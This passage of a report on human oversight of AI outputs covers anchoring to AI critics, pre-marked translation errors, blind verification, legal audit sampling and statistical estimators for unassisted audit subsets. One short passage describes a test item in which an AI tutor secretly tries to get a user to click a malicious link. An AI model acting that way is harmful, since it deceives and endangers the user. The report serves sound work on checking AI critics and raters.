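Agudo and colleagues imitated this process in two experiments. In the first, 150 people in Spain read witness testimony and judged how likely three defendants were to be guilty. A fictitious AI's assessments matched the testimony in the first two cases and contradicted it in the third. Half the participants saw each assessment before giving their own judgment, and half saw it afterward. Across the two experiments, wrong assessments made judgments less accurate, especially when people saw the assessments first.

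Part of this result is unavoidable, since an AI can't influence a judgment that someone has already given. But two earlier experiments described by Agudo and colleagues suggest that people also make better final decisions when they answer before seeing the AI's answer. Buçinca and colleagues asked people to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a dish. When the AI was wrong, people who had answered first did better and followed it less often than those who had seen its answer first, though they still followed it to some extent. Green and Chen asked people to estimate the chance that a defendant would miss a court date or be arrested before trial. Estimates were most accurate when people made one before seeing the algorithm's and another afterward, and less accurate when they saw the algorithm's first or never saw it.

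People may do better because they have to think the case through before they can rely on the AI. Or they may be reluctant to change their minds, in which case they would also reject good advice. That reluctance doesn't seem to have been a serious problem for the *DeepFact* experts, who judged first and still accepted most of the verifier's correct objections. But they were specialists, and no comparable group saw the verifier's verdicts first.

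A rater who judges before seeing the AI's comments must do all the work of an unassisted judgment and then read the comments as well, so the developer saves no time. But the rater's first verdict can later serve as audit data.

### Errors marked in advance

With pre-filling, the rater instead starts with the AI's work already in the form and corrects it, as contractors did with CriticGPT's comments. The best measurements of what this saves come from machine translation, where researchers compare systems every year at the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) and the human evaluation is expensive.

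In Error Span Annotation (ESA), a rater highlights each error in a translation, marks it as minor or major, and then scores the translation from 0 to 100. In *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024) added a tool based on GPT-4 that highlights errors before the rater starts. The rater can delete, change or add marks, and still gives the final score. They tested this with 21 professional translators on English-to-German translations.

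Pre-marking reduced the average time per segment, usually about a sentence, from 58 to 52 seconds. Time per marked error fell much further, from 71 to 31 seconds, but the AI had supplied most of the marks. The finished annotations contained 1.63 errors per segment, compared with 0.45 when raters worked alone. The AI had marked 1.51 errors per segment before the raters started. Average scores fell from 81.8 to 76.7. The raters may have noticed real errors they would otherwise have missed, or the highlighting may have made the translations look worse than they were.

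Zouhar and colleagues tested for blind trust by garbling part of some translations and leaving the garbled part unmarked. In one, "He postponed the meeting again yesterday" became "He postponed the meeting squirrels are never". Raters with pre-marked errors highlighted 71% of these planted flaws, compared with 56% for raters without, so the marks don't seem to have stopped them from searching elsewhere. But they scored the garbled version below the original only 76% of the time, compared with 86% for raters without the marks. Nonsense is also easy to spot, so a fluent mistranslation that the AI missed would be a harder test.

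The AI left about 24% of the segments unmarked, and raters made no changes to 88% of those. Zouhar and colleagues conclude that the AI misses few errors, and calculate that skipping the unmarked segments would save nearly a quarter of the budget while changing the order of only one pair of systems. But raters would also leave these segments unchanged if they took the absence of marks as a sign of quality. Distinguishing between these explanations requires labels from unassisted raters on the same segments, and a campaign that skipped those segments would have no human labels for them.

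Raters also agreed with one another more when they started from the same marks, but this is weak evidence of quality, for the reasons given earlier. Their scores also matched separate expert annotations more closely than unassisted scores did, which is better evidence. Pre-marking may therefore be a good way to compare translation systems, but Zouhar and colleagues warn against using it to test automatic metrics, because the labels favour the metric that supplied the marks. They also see a risk of bias toward translation systems built on the same model as that metric. Their assisted raters ranked a GPT-4 system first, which might be correct but is also what such a bias would produce.

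Planting errors that the AI misses tests only one kind of over-reliance. The other is accepting false marks. In *MQM Re-Annotation*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) tested this by adding false marks to text in which three people had found nothing wrong. Professional translators, who did not know where the marks came from, left 12.8% of them unchanged in Chinese-to-English translations and 24.8% in English-to-German ones. Most translators did better than these averages, but one kept 78.8%. A developer could use the same test to find the few raters who accept most false marks, since a team average would hide them.

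Riley and colleagues found that error marks from good AI systems brought translators' ratings closer to careful annotations that people had made and revised without AI. The time savings were small, at 12% for Chinese to English and 2% for English to German. The AI systems marked far fewer errors than the translators, who added about two new marks for every one they received. The translators evidently kept searching for errors, which may explain the improved quality and the small savings.

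The same experiment included an alternative that keeps the labels independent of AI. When translators revised their own annotations or a colleague's, they deleted some marks but added more, mostly for errors missed the first time. Agreement between separate groups of people also rose, and this agreement is informative because the groups had no source in common. But a second human pass takes extra labour, while the AI's marks take almost none.

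Pre-filling can also discourage raters from disagreeing by making it more work, as Beck and colleagues found when rejecting a suggestion required entering a correction. In the translation tool, raters could change an error's severity with one click, but to move a mark they had to delete it and draw a new one. Making suggestions as quick to reject as to accept should reduce this effect.

Later translation campaigns have kept the basic method. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, report that professional annotators used ESA for all but two of the language pairs with human evaluation. The evaluation software that Zouhar and Kocmi (2026) describe in *Pearmut* offers AI marks as an option. But models still judge translations differently from people. On the 2025 data, *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*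 (2026) found significantly higher agreement about where the errors were between people than between models and people. The agreement score for which segments had no errors was 0.47 between people and 0.05 to 0.37 for the models. A rater who starts from a model's marks may therefore have many false alarms to remove.

Showing raters several translations of the same text side by side, without AI marks, seems to save more time. In *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026), the time per segment fell by 31% with three translations, from 77.8 to 53.7 seconds, and different raters' scores were closer together. Raters read the source text once for all three, and an error they notice in one translation can alert them to the same error in another. However, they marked fewer errors per segment (1.5 compared with 1.9), and a translation scored slightly lower beside a better one. WMT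 (2026) planned to collect its human annotations this way and use them as reference labels for automatic error detectors, for which AI marks would be unsuitable.

### Letting people set the standard

Dietz, whose work on search evaluation described the rubber-stamp effect, argues in the essay *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* that both common arrangements waste people's expertise. When people correct an AI judge's scores, the scores influence them, and developers who feed the corrections back into the judge reinforce its mistakes. When people grade long answers alone, the labels are independent but often poor, because a complex answer is hard to sum up in one number. Raters interpret the instructions differently, overlook things, and change their criteria as they see more answers.

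Dietz proposes that people should decide what matters in an answer and AI should check whether it is there. For each question, an expert lists the pieces of information that a good answer must contain, known as nuggets. A language model searches each answer for these nuggets, and the score depends on how many it contains. If the question is why a lake has turned green, the expert might list algae, the nutrients that feed them, and the usual sources of those nutrients.

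This keeps the most important judgment independent, since the expert writes the list without seeing the AI's opinion of any answer. The model can still make mistakes in matching, but a person can check whether one paragraph mentions fertilizer much faster than she can grade a whole report. However, a list of required facts doesn't catch false statements that the expert didn't anticipate, so an answer could contain every required fact and still be dangerously wrong. And if experts discover some of their criteria only by reading answers, as Dietz acknowledges, a list written in advance will be incomplete.

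The essay reports no experiment comparing this arrangement with the others. Dietz also wants to spare experts repetitive reading by showing them which parts of an answer match nuggets they have already listed. That would bring back some AI influence, because an expert may read the matched passages less carefully.

Xu and colleagues tested nearly the opposite arrangement, and its failures give Dietz's proposal some indirect support. GPT-5-mini divided each question into about nine smaller ones, answered those it was confident about, and sent the remaining fifth to people. It then combined all the answers into a final one. Accuracy rose from 45% to 55% on factual questions with several separate steps, but every final answer on the deception items was wrong.

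In one conversation, an AI tutor was secretly trying to get the user to click a malicious link. The model that divided the evaluation into smaller questions for raters produced ten about gardening, covering weeds, groundcover plants and how to keep cats away, and none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. The sample was small, with only 30 deception items before the researchers set some aside for calibration, and better instructions might fix this mistake. Still, it shows that when an AI chooses the questions, raters can answer every one correctly and never get the chance to notice the problem.

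The following table compares the main options. The gains come from different tasks and raters, so they don't give a ranking.

| Arrangement | Measured gain | Cost to independence |
|---|---|---|
| Search results and quotations | 6 points for newer raters on low-confidence sentences; no clear gain for practised raters | Small, but the AI chooses the evidence |
| The same, with reasoning and judgments | About 15 points where the AI is right | About 16 points lost where the AI is wrong; labels greatly overstate the AI's accuracy |
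| Debate between two AI outputs | None | None detected |
| Two candidate answers | 17 points where the AI is right | 61% of raters adopt a suggestion when the AI is wrong |
| Routing to unassisted raters | 0.4 to 1.6 points over the AI alone in the first tests | None on routed items, but no human labels where the AI is confident |
| Rater judges first, then sees the AI's view | Better decisions when the AI is wrong | None for the first label, some for the revised one; no time saved |
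| Errors marked in advance | 2% to 12% less time; closer match to expert annotations | Labels favour the AI that made the marks |
| Several outputs side by side | 31% less time with three translations | No AI influence, but outputs slightly affect one another's scores |
| People list what matters, AI does the matching | Not yet measured against the alternatives | The standard stays independent, but the matching does not |

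## Setting up an unassisted audit subset

A developer can give raters an AI critic for most of the work and still keep a check on the critic by having people label a small random sample of items, the audit subset, without AI help. Before labelling starts, the developer has to decide which items go into the subset, how many, who labels them, and how to keep those people from getting AI help. Mistakes at this stage are hard to correct later, because discarded items may be unrecoverable and raters can't forget critiques they have already seen.

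### Drawing items before the critic filters them

The developer should pick audit items at random from everything the AI system produced, before any critic has filtered or ranked the outputs. A simple method is to give each output a random number when it arrives and save a copy if the number falls below a cutoff. The developer needs the copy because later steps may delete outputs in which the critic found nothing wrong.

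Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 answers contain an error. As in the earlier example, the critic flags 600 of the faulty answers along with 1,800 sound ones, and only these 2,400 go to raters. An audit of the flagged answers would show that a quarter contain an error, which is a fair measure of the critic's false alarms. But the result would be the same if the critic had missed no errors instead of 400. The missed errors are among the 7,600 answers that nobody read, so auditing more of the flagged answers wouldn't reveal them. TREC's filtered condition had the same limitation, since assessors never saw the passages that UMBRELA had removed.

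### Samples of discarded documents in legal review

Lawyers have argued about this problem for years. In an American lawsuit, each side must hand over the documents that fit the other side's requests, which are called responsive documents. A company may have millions of files, so its lawyers often use software that learns from reviewers' decisions and moves the documents most likely to be responsive to the top of the list. Reviewers read down the list until few responsive documents turn up, and they leave the rest, which lawyers call the null set, unread.

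The parties in *City of Rockford et al. v. Mallinckrodt ARD Inc. et al* (2021) disagreed about how to check such a search. The plaintiffs wanted a random sample of the null set. The defendants offered to discuss more search terms if the plaintiffs reasonably believed that some category of document was missing. This offer works only if the plaintiffs can guess what is in documents they have never seen. A developer who waits for users to complain about a critic's misses is in a similar position.

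A widely copied procedure comes from a price-fixing case, the U.S. District Court, N.D. Illinois' *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation* (2018). Where a party has used ranking software, the order requires three random samples:

- 500 documents that the review identified as responsive
- 500 documents that a human reviewer rejected
- 2,000 documents that the software kept from reviewers

A lawyer who knows the case then judges all 3,000 in one batch, without knowing which group a document came from or what anyone decided about it before. The party scales each group's result up to the group's full size and calculates recall, the share of all responsive documents that the review found.

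Douglas Forrest's article *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, published by ACEDS, an association of legal technology specialists, uses invented numbers to show why all three samples matter.

| | Accepted by reviewers | Rejected by reviewers | Never read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 250,000 | 750,000 | 4,000,000 |
| Sample size | 500 | 500 | 2,000 |
| Responsive documents in the sample | 450 | 200 | 40 |
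| Estimated responsive documents | 225,000 | 300,000 | 80,000 |

The review found 225,000 of about 605,000 responsive documents, so its recall was 37%. A party that sampled only the unread documents and trusted its reviewers about the rest would calculate recall as 250,000 out of 330,000, or 76%. Reviewers had read and wrongly rejected most of the missed documents.

Forrest advises plaintiffs, who benefit from stricter checks, but real reviews show similar gaps. He cites a 2024 comparison in which sampling only the unread documents overstated recall by 16 to 36 points in five instances. He also quotes a June 2026 working paper from the law firm Redgrave, whose study covered 45,004 documents and a team of 24 reviewers, as Cameron reports in *Gen AI TAR*. The software's own check put recall at 100%, because a sample of the documents it discarded contained no responsive ones. When an expert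 judged a random sample of the whole collection without knowing the earlier decisions, recall was 64%.

Audits of raters need to cover the same three groups: answers that assisted raters marked as flawed, those they approved, and those the critic withheld from them. A random draw at the start covers all three automatically. A developer who has saved every discarded item can also sample each group later, as in the Illinois order, and take more items from the groups where errors are rare.

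One weakness of the legal procedure is that the court's samples come from the documents left after keyword searches. Forrest points out that if the keywords keep half of the responsive documents and the review finds 70% of those, total recall is only 35%. Courts also disagree about how much checking to require. *When the AI Is the Reviewer* (Berman, Ghavi and colleagues, 2026) describes a June 2026 ruling that let LinkedIn filter documents by keyword before an AI review and keep its estimates of missed documents private. Two days later, another judge in the same district ordered a company to hand over a random sample of the training documents that its reviewers had rejected. The LinkedIn ruling was based on cost and on what the parties had agreed, so it isn't evidence that filtering first is harmless. A developer should draw the audit sample before applying any filter, including simple ones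 that don't use AI.

The order also instructs the parties not to rely on the recall figure alone. It describes recall of 70% to 80% as consistent with an adequate review, but the parties are also to consider whether the missed documents were new and important or mostly duplicates. Someone should likewise read the errors an audit finds, since ten misses of one dangerous kind may matter more than thirty scattered typos.

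### Rare and high-stakes items

A purely random audit includes few items of any rare kind. If 500 of 10,000 answers give medical advice, a random sample of 400 will contain about 20 medical answers, too few for a reliable estimate of how often such answers are wrong. The developer could instead draw 200 medical answers and 200 others, choosing randomly within each group.

Medical answers are now heavily over-represented, so the developer has to weight the results. Each sampled medical answer stands for 500/200 = 2.5 answers, and each of the others stands for 9,500/200 = 47.5. Suppose the raters find 30 errors in the medical sample and 10 in the other sample. The raw error rate is 40/400, or 10%, but the weighted rate is (30 × 2.5 + 10 × 47.5)/10,000, or 5.5%.

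If nobody records the weights, people can later calculate only the unweighted 10%, which doesn't describe any real population. Over-sampling also makes the overall estimate less precise. The margin of error here is about 2.9 points, compared with 2.2 for a purely random sample of 400. That loss of precision seems worthwhile for ten times as many medical answers. Every kind of item must keep some chance of selection, however small, because weighting can't make up for a group with no items in the sample.

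### How many items to label

Suppose about 10% of items have an error and the developer wants to know the rate to within 3 points. For a random sample of n items, the standard error of an observed rate p is the square root of p(1−p)/n. A 95% margin of error is 1.96 times that. Setting the margin to 0.03 and solving for n gives

n = 1.96² × 0.1 × 0.9 / 0.03² = 384.2,

which rounds up to 385.

A different calculation applies if the sample contains no errors. If the true error rate is p, the chance that 300 random items are all free of errors is (1−p)³⁰⁰, which is 4.9% when p is 1%. So if the developer finds no errors in 300 items, they can say with about 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%. A common shortcut for this upper limit is 3 divided by the number of items.

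Both calculations need far more items when errors are rare. The table shows how many items it takes to estimate an error rate to within three tenths of its value (10% to within 3 points, 1% to within 0.3 points), and how many error-free items it takes to rule out a higher rate.

| Error rate | Items to estimate it | Error-free items to rule out a higher rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 385 | 29 |
| 5% | about 810 | 59 |
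| 1% | about 4,230 | 299 |
| 0.1% | about 42,600 | 2,995 |

If the true error rate is 0.1%, a sample of 300 items has a 74% chance of containing no errors. Finding no errors in an audit of that size therefore doesn't rule out a 0.1% error rate, which may be unacceptable if the errors are dangerous.

These figures assume that the raters notice every error. If they catch only 40%, as in the earlier example, finding no errors in 300 items rules out only error rates above 2.5%. The developer can measure what raters miss by planting errors in extra items.

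Measuring the critic's recall takes a larger audit than measuring the error rate, because recall is estimated only from the errors that raters find. If 10% of items have an error and raters catch 40% of them, 385 items yield about 15 errors. With a true recall of 60%, the margin of error is about 24 points either way. Narrowing it to 10 points takes about 93 errors, or about 2,300 items.

The developer should also spread the items over many raters, since one person's judgments tend to err in the same direction. If the correlation between two judgments by the same rater is 0.05, the formula for panels implies that 385 items shared among 5 raters provide about as much information as 80 independent ones, compared with about 257 if they are shared among 35 raters.

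At the TREC pace of half a minute per item, rating 385 items takes just over three hours. At the 50 minutes per item that CriticGPT's contractors needed, it takes about 320 hours, and rating the 2,300 items needed for a good recall estimate takes over 1,900. For long items, many developers will have to accept a rough estimate or combine several months of audits, which works only if the critic hasn't changed in the meantime.

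### Whether the critic's influence outlasts its help

The audit could go to separate raters who never use the critic, to raters who rotate between assisted and unassisted work, or to the usual raters, who would record a judgment before the critic's comments appear. Separate raters are the most expensive choice, but they are worth the money if working with a critic changes how people judge without one.

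The clearest evidence that it does comes from experiments by Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*. Participants looked at simulated tissue samples and judged whether most cells were dark or light, supposedly to diagnose a disease. A fictitious AI labelled most samples correctly but always mislabelled one kind, in which 40% of the cells were one colour and 60% the other, though the right answer was still fairly easy to see.

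In an experiment with 199 online participants, people with the AI misjudged 35% of these samples. After the researchers withdrew it, the same people misjudged 18%, compared with 5% for people who had never had it. In another experiment, the error rate fell only from 37% with the AI to 33% without it. About 81% of the participants in that experiment said they had noticed the AI making mistakes.

The AI also influenced how people labelled samples that it had never labelled. When the two colours were equally common, so that no answer was right, people who had used the AI were more likely to lean towards its mistake. Their unassisted labels on these samples were therefore not independent of the AI.

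The order of work made a large difference. People who started without the AI misjudged only 7% of the critical samples in that phase, but 37% once they had the AI. A developer who rotates raters should therefore collect each rater's audit labels before that rater first uses the critic.

Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, repeated the experiment with a general warning about AI mistakes. After the AI was withdrawn, error rates on the critical samples were 24% for people who had used it without a warning, 15% for people who had used it with one, and 6% for people who had never used it. The researchers conclude that the warning helped. The difference between the warned and unwarned groups was not significant in this experiment, but the warning roughly halved the errors in another experiment in the same paper. A warning takes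 little effort and is worth including, but it doesn't make a rater who has used the AI equivalent to one who hasn't.

Neither paper contains much about how long the influence lasts. In the 2026 experiment, the whole task took about 13 minutes, and the unassisted part came right after the assisted part. The AI's error was also unusually consistent, which probably made it easier for participants to pick up.

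### Evidence from colonoscopy

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had begun using AI on some days but not others. In the three months before the AI arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations (226 of 795). In the three months afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI (145 of 648), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

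Loss of skill or attention may explain the fall, but other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended a national screening programme, which freed capacity, and the centres did nearly twice as many colonoscopies as before. The patients were slightly younger and included more men. The fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, but they could not adjust for workload. It was also largest at the centres that had started with the highest rates, as expected if some of those rates had been high by chance. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other study with direct evidence of deskilling, and lists seasonal changes and shifts in the mix of patients as possible explanations.

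A Norwegian trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of working with AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before the AI was introduced and 27.2% after it was removed. For the seven inexperienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but the increase was not statistically significant.

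Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors did worse because they were still using AI on other days, and that the effect may fade once the AI is gone. That would favor rotation with long breaks. But they also describe a three-year Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues, in which doctors' detection rates without AI held up during a period when they were also using it. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on that study, calls the result a reassuring signal. Pedersen and colleagues caution that the doctors may have improved with practice over that time, which could hide a loss of skill. So continued exposure to AI may have harmed the Polish doctors, but it doesn't seem to harm everyone.

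If raters become generally less skilled or attentive, they find fewer errors in the audit, and the estimate of the critic's recall becomes less precise but stays about right. If they pick up the critic's particular mistakes, the estimate becomes biased. Suppose raters who used to find 40% of all errors still find 40% of those the critic flags, but only 25% of those it misses. The critic's true recall of 60% would then appear to be 71%.

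A less skilled comparison group can also make assistance look better than it is. In the Polish study, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations with AI, which was 2.9 percentage points above their unassisted rate in the same months but 3.1 points below their rate before they began using AI. The drop from the earlier rate was not statistically significant, but a developer who keeps only current unassisted labels could not see such a drop at all, so it is worth collecting some unassisted labels before introducing the critic.

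### Choosing the audit raters

The table summarizes the options.

| Audit raters | Advantage | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Separate raters who never use the critic | No influence from the critic | Highest cost; they may differ in skill from the other raters |
| New raters, who join the assisted group later | Little extra recruitment | The supply depends on staff turnover |
| Raters who rotate back and forth | Easy to schedule | They may bring the critic's mistakes with them |
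| The usual raters, judging before help appears | One reading produces both kinds of label | The same influence, and less effort if they expect help |

Some evidence supports the last risk. Budzyń and colleagues cite a mammography experiment in which people detected less when they expected computer support. A developer who records raters' first judgments could withhold the critic's comments on a random share of items, without saying in advance which ones, so that raters can't count on a second chance.

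Separate raters seem best for an audit of the critic, followed by new raters. The developer should assign people to the audit group at random where possible, so that it doesn't end up with all the strongest or weakest raters. If only experienced users of the critic are available, the developer can test them on items that the critic gets wrong and whose correct answers are known. If they make the critic's mistakes more often than people who have never used it, their labels can't serve as an independent check.

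### Blind verification

Fingerprint laboratories have a written procedure for getting an independent second judgment. After one examiner compares a crime-scene print with a suspect's, another usually verifies the conclusion. In open verification, the second examiner knows the first one's conclusion. In blind verification, as the OSAC Lexicon defines it, the second examiner knows neither the conclusion nor the observations behind it.

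SWGFAST, a working group of fingerprint specialists, puts a coordinator in charge of blind verification in its *Standard for the Application of Blind Verification of Friction Ridge Examinations* (2012). The coordinator chooses the verifier and supplies unmarked images. The verifier must not know who did the first examination, must not have worked on the case, and must not consult anyone who has. The coordinator then compares the two conclusions and handles any disagreement.

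An audit of AI-assisted labels can copy most of this. A coordinator who isn't responsible for the critic's results should hold the list of audit items and remove highlights, scores and comments from each one. The coordinator should also mix the items with others so that raters can't tell why they received them. Forrest mentions that checkers in legal reviews can become biased when they know that every document they see has already been rejected. The raters should not discuss audit items with colleagues who have seen the critic's output. The coordinator should also keep the items from the people who train the critic, because they might tune the critic to those items.

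The standard suggests choosing some cases at random, such as 10% of them or 25 a year for each examiner. By the earlier shortcut, 25 error-free cases rule out only error rates above about 12%, which is a weak check on one person. A laboratory can learn more by pooling cases from several examiners. The standard also requires blind verification for complex or disputed cases. A developer may likewise want second opinions on difficult items, but should leave hand-picked items out of the audit's averages.

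No complete, well-designed and published study has compared the costs and benefits of blind and open verification, according to OSAC's *Blind Verifications in Friction Ridge Examinations* (2025), a statement of research needs from a US forensic standards organization. The statement also calls blind verification costly. The standards body of the American Academy of Forensic Sciences (AAFS) refused a commenter's request to recommend it wherever possible. The missing evidence matters less for an audit than for a crime laboratory, because the laboratory needs the most accurate conclusion, which an open verifier may sometimes supply, while an audit needs an independent one.

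### Keeping AI out of the work

Telling raters to work alone is no longer enough, because anyone with a browser can ask a chatbot. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk et al., 2026) reports a survey of 155 researchers, mostly in language technology. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from online workers, 44 had seen answers that they believed a language model had written. The share was 60% among those with more than five years' experience, so some of the less experienced researchers may not have noticed such answers. The paper also cites an estimate that 30% to 40% of online workers used language models to produce text, and a survey in which 34% of participants on one platform admitted to it.

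These figures are all for written answers. Workers who only have to click "correct" or "incorrect" have less to gain from a chatbot, so the share who use one may be lower, but covert use would also be harder to notice. Among the 44 researchers, the most common warning signs were a style typical of AI and unusually fast completion, each mentioned by 64%, and a click has no writing style to check. The developer could ask for a short written reason with each label, but people are tempted to use a chatbot for that kind of writing.

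Automatic detectors of AI-written text are too unreliable to settle individual cases, particularly when a person has edited the text. A rater's mistakes on items with known answers might be better evidence. If she repeatedly makes the same unusual mistakes as a popular chatbot, and raters working under supervision don't, she has probably used it.

Of the researchers who had seen chatbot use, 31 had taken precautions beforehand. About two thirds of these had warned workers, and about a third had disabled copying and pasting. Workers used chatbots anyway, though they might have done so more without the precautions. Velutharambath and colleagues add that a warning may give some workers the idea of using a chatbot.

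Stricter controls seem able to prevent most copying. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), 165 online workers labelled political science texts with copying and pasting disabled, checks for automated responses, and no more than 20 texts each. The workers agreed with human coders less than language models did. If most of them had secretly used a good model, they should have matched the coders about as well as the models did. Their lower agreement also shows that keeping AI out doesn't make the labels good. For difficult material, it may be better to pay a few specialists to work in a supervised room or on a locked-down computer.

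The developer also has to define what "unassisted" allows. Search engines now often show an AI-written answer above the links, so a rater who looks up a claim may read an AI's assessment of it without meaning to. The rules should name the permitted tools, for example a search service that returns only links, a fixed collection of sources, and a code editor with AI suggestions switched off. Some web pages will still contain AI-written text, which no rule can fully prevent. Banning all searches would avoid the problem but would also make raters worse at checking facts, so it makes sense only when raters can judge the item without outside information.

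Pay and deadlines have to make unassisted work practical. A rater paid per item earns less per hour by working carefully alone than by pasting the items into a chatbot. Hourly pay removes that incentive. The time limit should come from a trial with supervised, unassisted raters, since a limit based on assisted work may be impossible to meet without help.

### Recording exposure for each label

Some AI influence will get through, so the developer should record what each rater had seen before giving each label. A useful record contains:

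- the rater, the date and the time spent
- everything on the screen, and the tools the rater could use
- any AI output about the item that the rater saw, including by accident
- whether the rater had used this critic before, how much, and how recently
- the item's weight and its path through the filters

Raters have to report accidental exposure themselves, and they will do so only if they aren't penalized for it. A fifth of the 44 researchers who had seen chatbot use said workers had told them about it voluntarily. More than a third had rejected workers' submissions, and as many had blocked workers, which gives other workers a reason to keep quiet.

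When a rater reports having seen an AI answer, the developer should keep the label, mark it as exposed, and ask another rater to judge the same item unassisted. Replacing the item would bias the sample. Raters are more likely to seek help with difficult items, so the audit would gradually lose the items on which people and critics are most likely to fail.

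## Estimating label error from the audit subset

After an audit, a developer has assisted labels for every item and unassisted labels for a random few hundred. Suppose assisted raters labelled 10,000 outputs and marked 12% as faulty, and other raters judged a random 400 of the 10,000 without AI help. The two sets of labels on the 400 compare as follows.

| | Assisted rater: faulty | Assisted rater: sound |
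|---|---|---|
| Unassisted rater: faulty | 40 | 20 |
| Unassisted rater: sound | 8 | 332 |

### The difference estimator

Unassisted raters marked 20 outputs (5%) that assisted raters had accepted, and accepted 8 (2%) that assisted raters had marked. So they marked 3 points more overall. Adding this gap to the 12% gives an estimate that unassisted raters would have marked 15% of all 10,000 outputs. Statisticians call this the difference estimator. If a faulty label counts as 1 and a sound one as 0, then

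estimate = mean of all assisted labels + mean of (unassisted label − assisted label) over the audited items.

The gap on each item is 1, −1 or 0, and its variance is 0.05 + 0.02 − 0.03² = 0.0691. Dividing by 400 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 1.3 points, so the 95% margin of error is 2.6 points. The developer could instead ignore the assisted labels and count the 60 outputs that unassisted raters marked. That also gives 15%, but the variance is 0.15 × 0.85 = 0.1275 and the margin of error is 3.5 points.

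The difference estimator is more precise because it removes much of the error that comes from which outputs happen to be audited. If the audit happened to include too many faulty outputs, assisted raters might have marked 14% of it and unassisted raters 17%. The gap would still be 3 points, and the developer would add it to the 12% for all 10,000 outputs. Unassisted labels alone would need about 740 audited items to be as precise. At the pace of CriticGPT's contractors, the difference estimator saves about 280 hours of work.

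The gain depends on the two kinds of label mostly agreeing. If they disagreed on more than about 13% of the items instead of 7%, with the same 3-point gap, the difference estimator would be less precise than the audit alone. Assisted raters shouldn't know which items are in the audit, because they might take more care over them. If the developer has over-sampled some kinds of item, both averages should weight each item to correct for this. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) gives a weighted version of the method for surveys.

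The difference estimator corrects only the overall rate. The developer learns that unassisted raters would have marked about 300 more of the 10,000 outputs, but not which ones, so the developer can't use the estimate to correct the labels in the training data.

### Double sampling and prediction-powered inference

Survey statisticians have long combined measurements this way. In double sampling, also called two-phase sampling, they measure a large sample cheaply and take a more expensive measurement of a subsample. *PPI is the Difference Estimator* (Mozer, 2026) traces the estimator to work by Cassel and colleagues in 1976.

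Machine-learning researchers know the method as prediction-powered inference (PPI), from the 2023 paper *Prediction-Powered Inference* by Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues. A model predicts the answer for every item, and researchers have trusted labels for a few. They correct the average prediction using the average prediction error on the labelled items, called the rectifier. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues proved that the resulting confidence intervals are valid however bad the model is, although a better model makes them narrower. They acknowledge that for a simple average this is the difference estimator, and they extend the idea to medians, regression coefficients and other quantities.

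In an audit of raters, the assisted labels take the place of the model's predictions. The theory doesn't depend on where predictions come from, so it also applies to labels from a person who has read an AI's critique.

A refinement called PPI++ gives the cheap labels a weight, λ:

estimate = unassisted rate in the audit + λ × (assisted rate overall − assisted rate in the audit).

With λ = 1, this is the difference estimator, and with λ = 0 it ignores the assisted labels. The best λ depends on how closely the two kinds of label match. Here it is about 0.78, which narrows the margin only from 2.6 to 2.5 points. The choice of λ matters more when the labels often disagree, because a low λ then keeps the assisted labels from making the estimate worse.

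The developer must not use the audited items to improve the critic. If the critic is tuned on them, the gap will be smaller on those items than on the rest, and the correction will be too small. *Model-assisted estimation with a training subsample* (2026) studies the statistical dependence that this overlap creates.

### AI judges with small human samples

PPI has become a common way to correct the scores of AI judges. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) lists eight papers from 2024 to 2026 that use it to combine judges' scores with human feedback. Most such methods assume a sampling plan fixed in advance. A developer who sends raters extra items wherever early results look interesting needs a different version, such as the one this paper develops for ranking models.

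In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) tested corrected versions of nine common statistical tests in simulations and on real judges' scores. Arawjo recommends at least 30 human labels for each system under comparison. The accompanying software reports no corrected results below 15 labels, partly because earlier researchers had found that PPI can do worse than the human labels alone when there are very few of them. Even 30 is a bare minimum, since an audit of that size in the example above would contain about two disagreements and have a margin of error of more than 9 points.

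Arawjo also gives a formula for how many human labels the combined data are worth. If n is the number of audited items, N the total number of items and ρ the correlation between assisted and unassisted labels, the effective sample size is n / (1 − ρ²(1 − n/N)). In the example ρ² is 0.50, so the 400 unassisted labels are worth about 770. More assisted labels would add little, because at this correlation the effective sample size cannot exceed twice the number of audited items. Arawjo suggests aiming for a ρ² of at least 0.4, which makes the effective sample size about one and a half times the number of human labels, and considers a judge with a ρ² below 0.2 not worth using.

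Many researchers check that a judge agrees well with people and then analyze its scores as if people had given them. Arawjo found that this can produce a false finding even when agreement is very high. When a simulated judge was biased but two groups were equally good, tests on its yes-or-no scores found a difference about 37% of the time at a kappa of 0.81, compared with 5% for a sound test. On five-point ratings, the risk was highest when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, probably because a small consistent bias looks statistically significant when the judge makes little random error.

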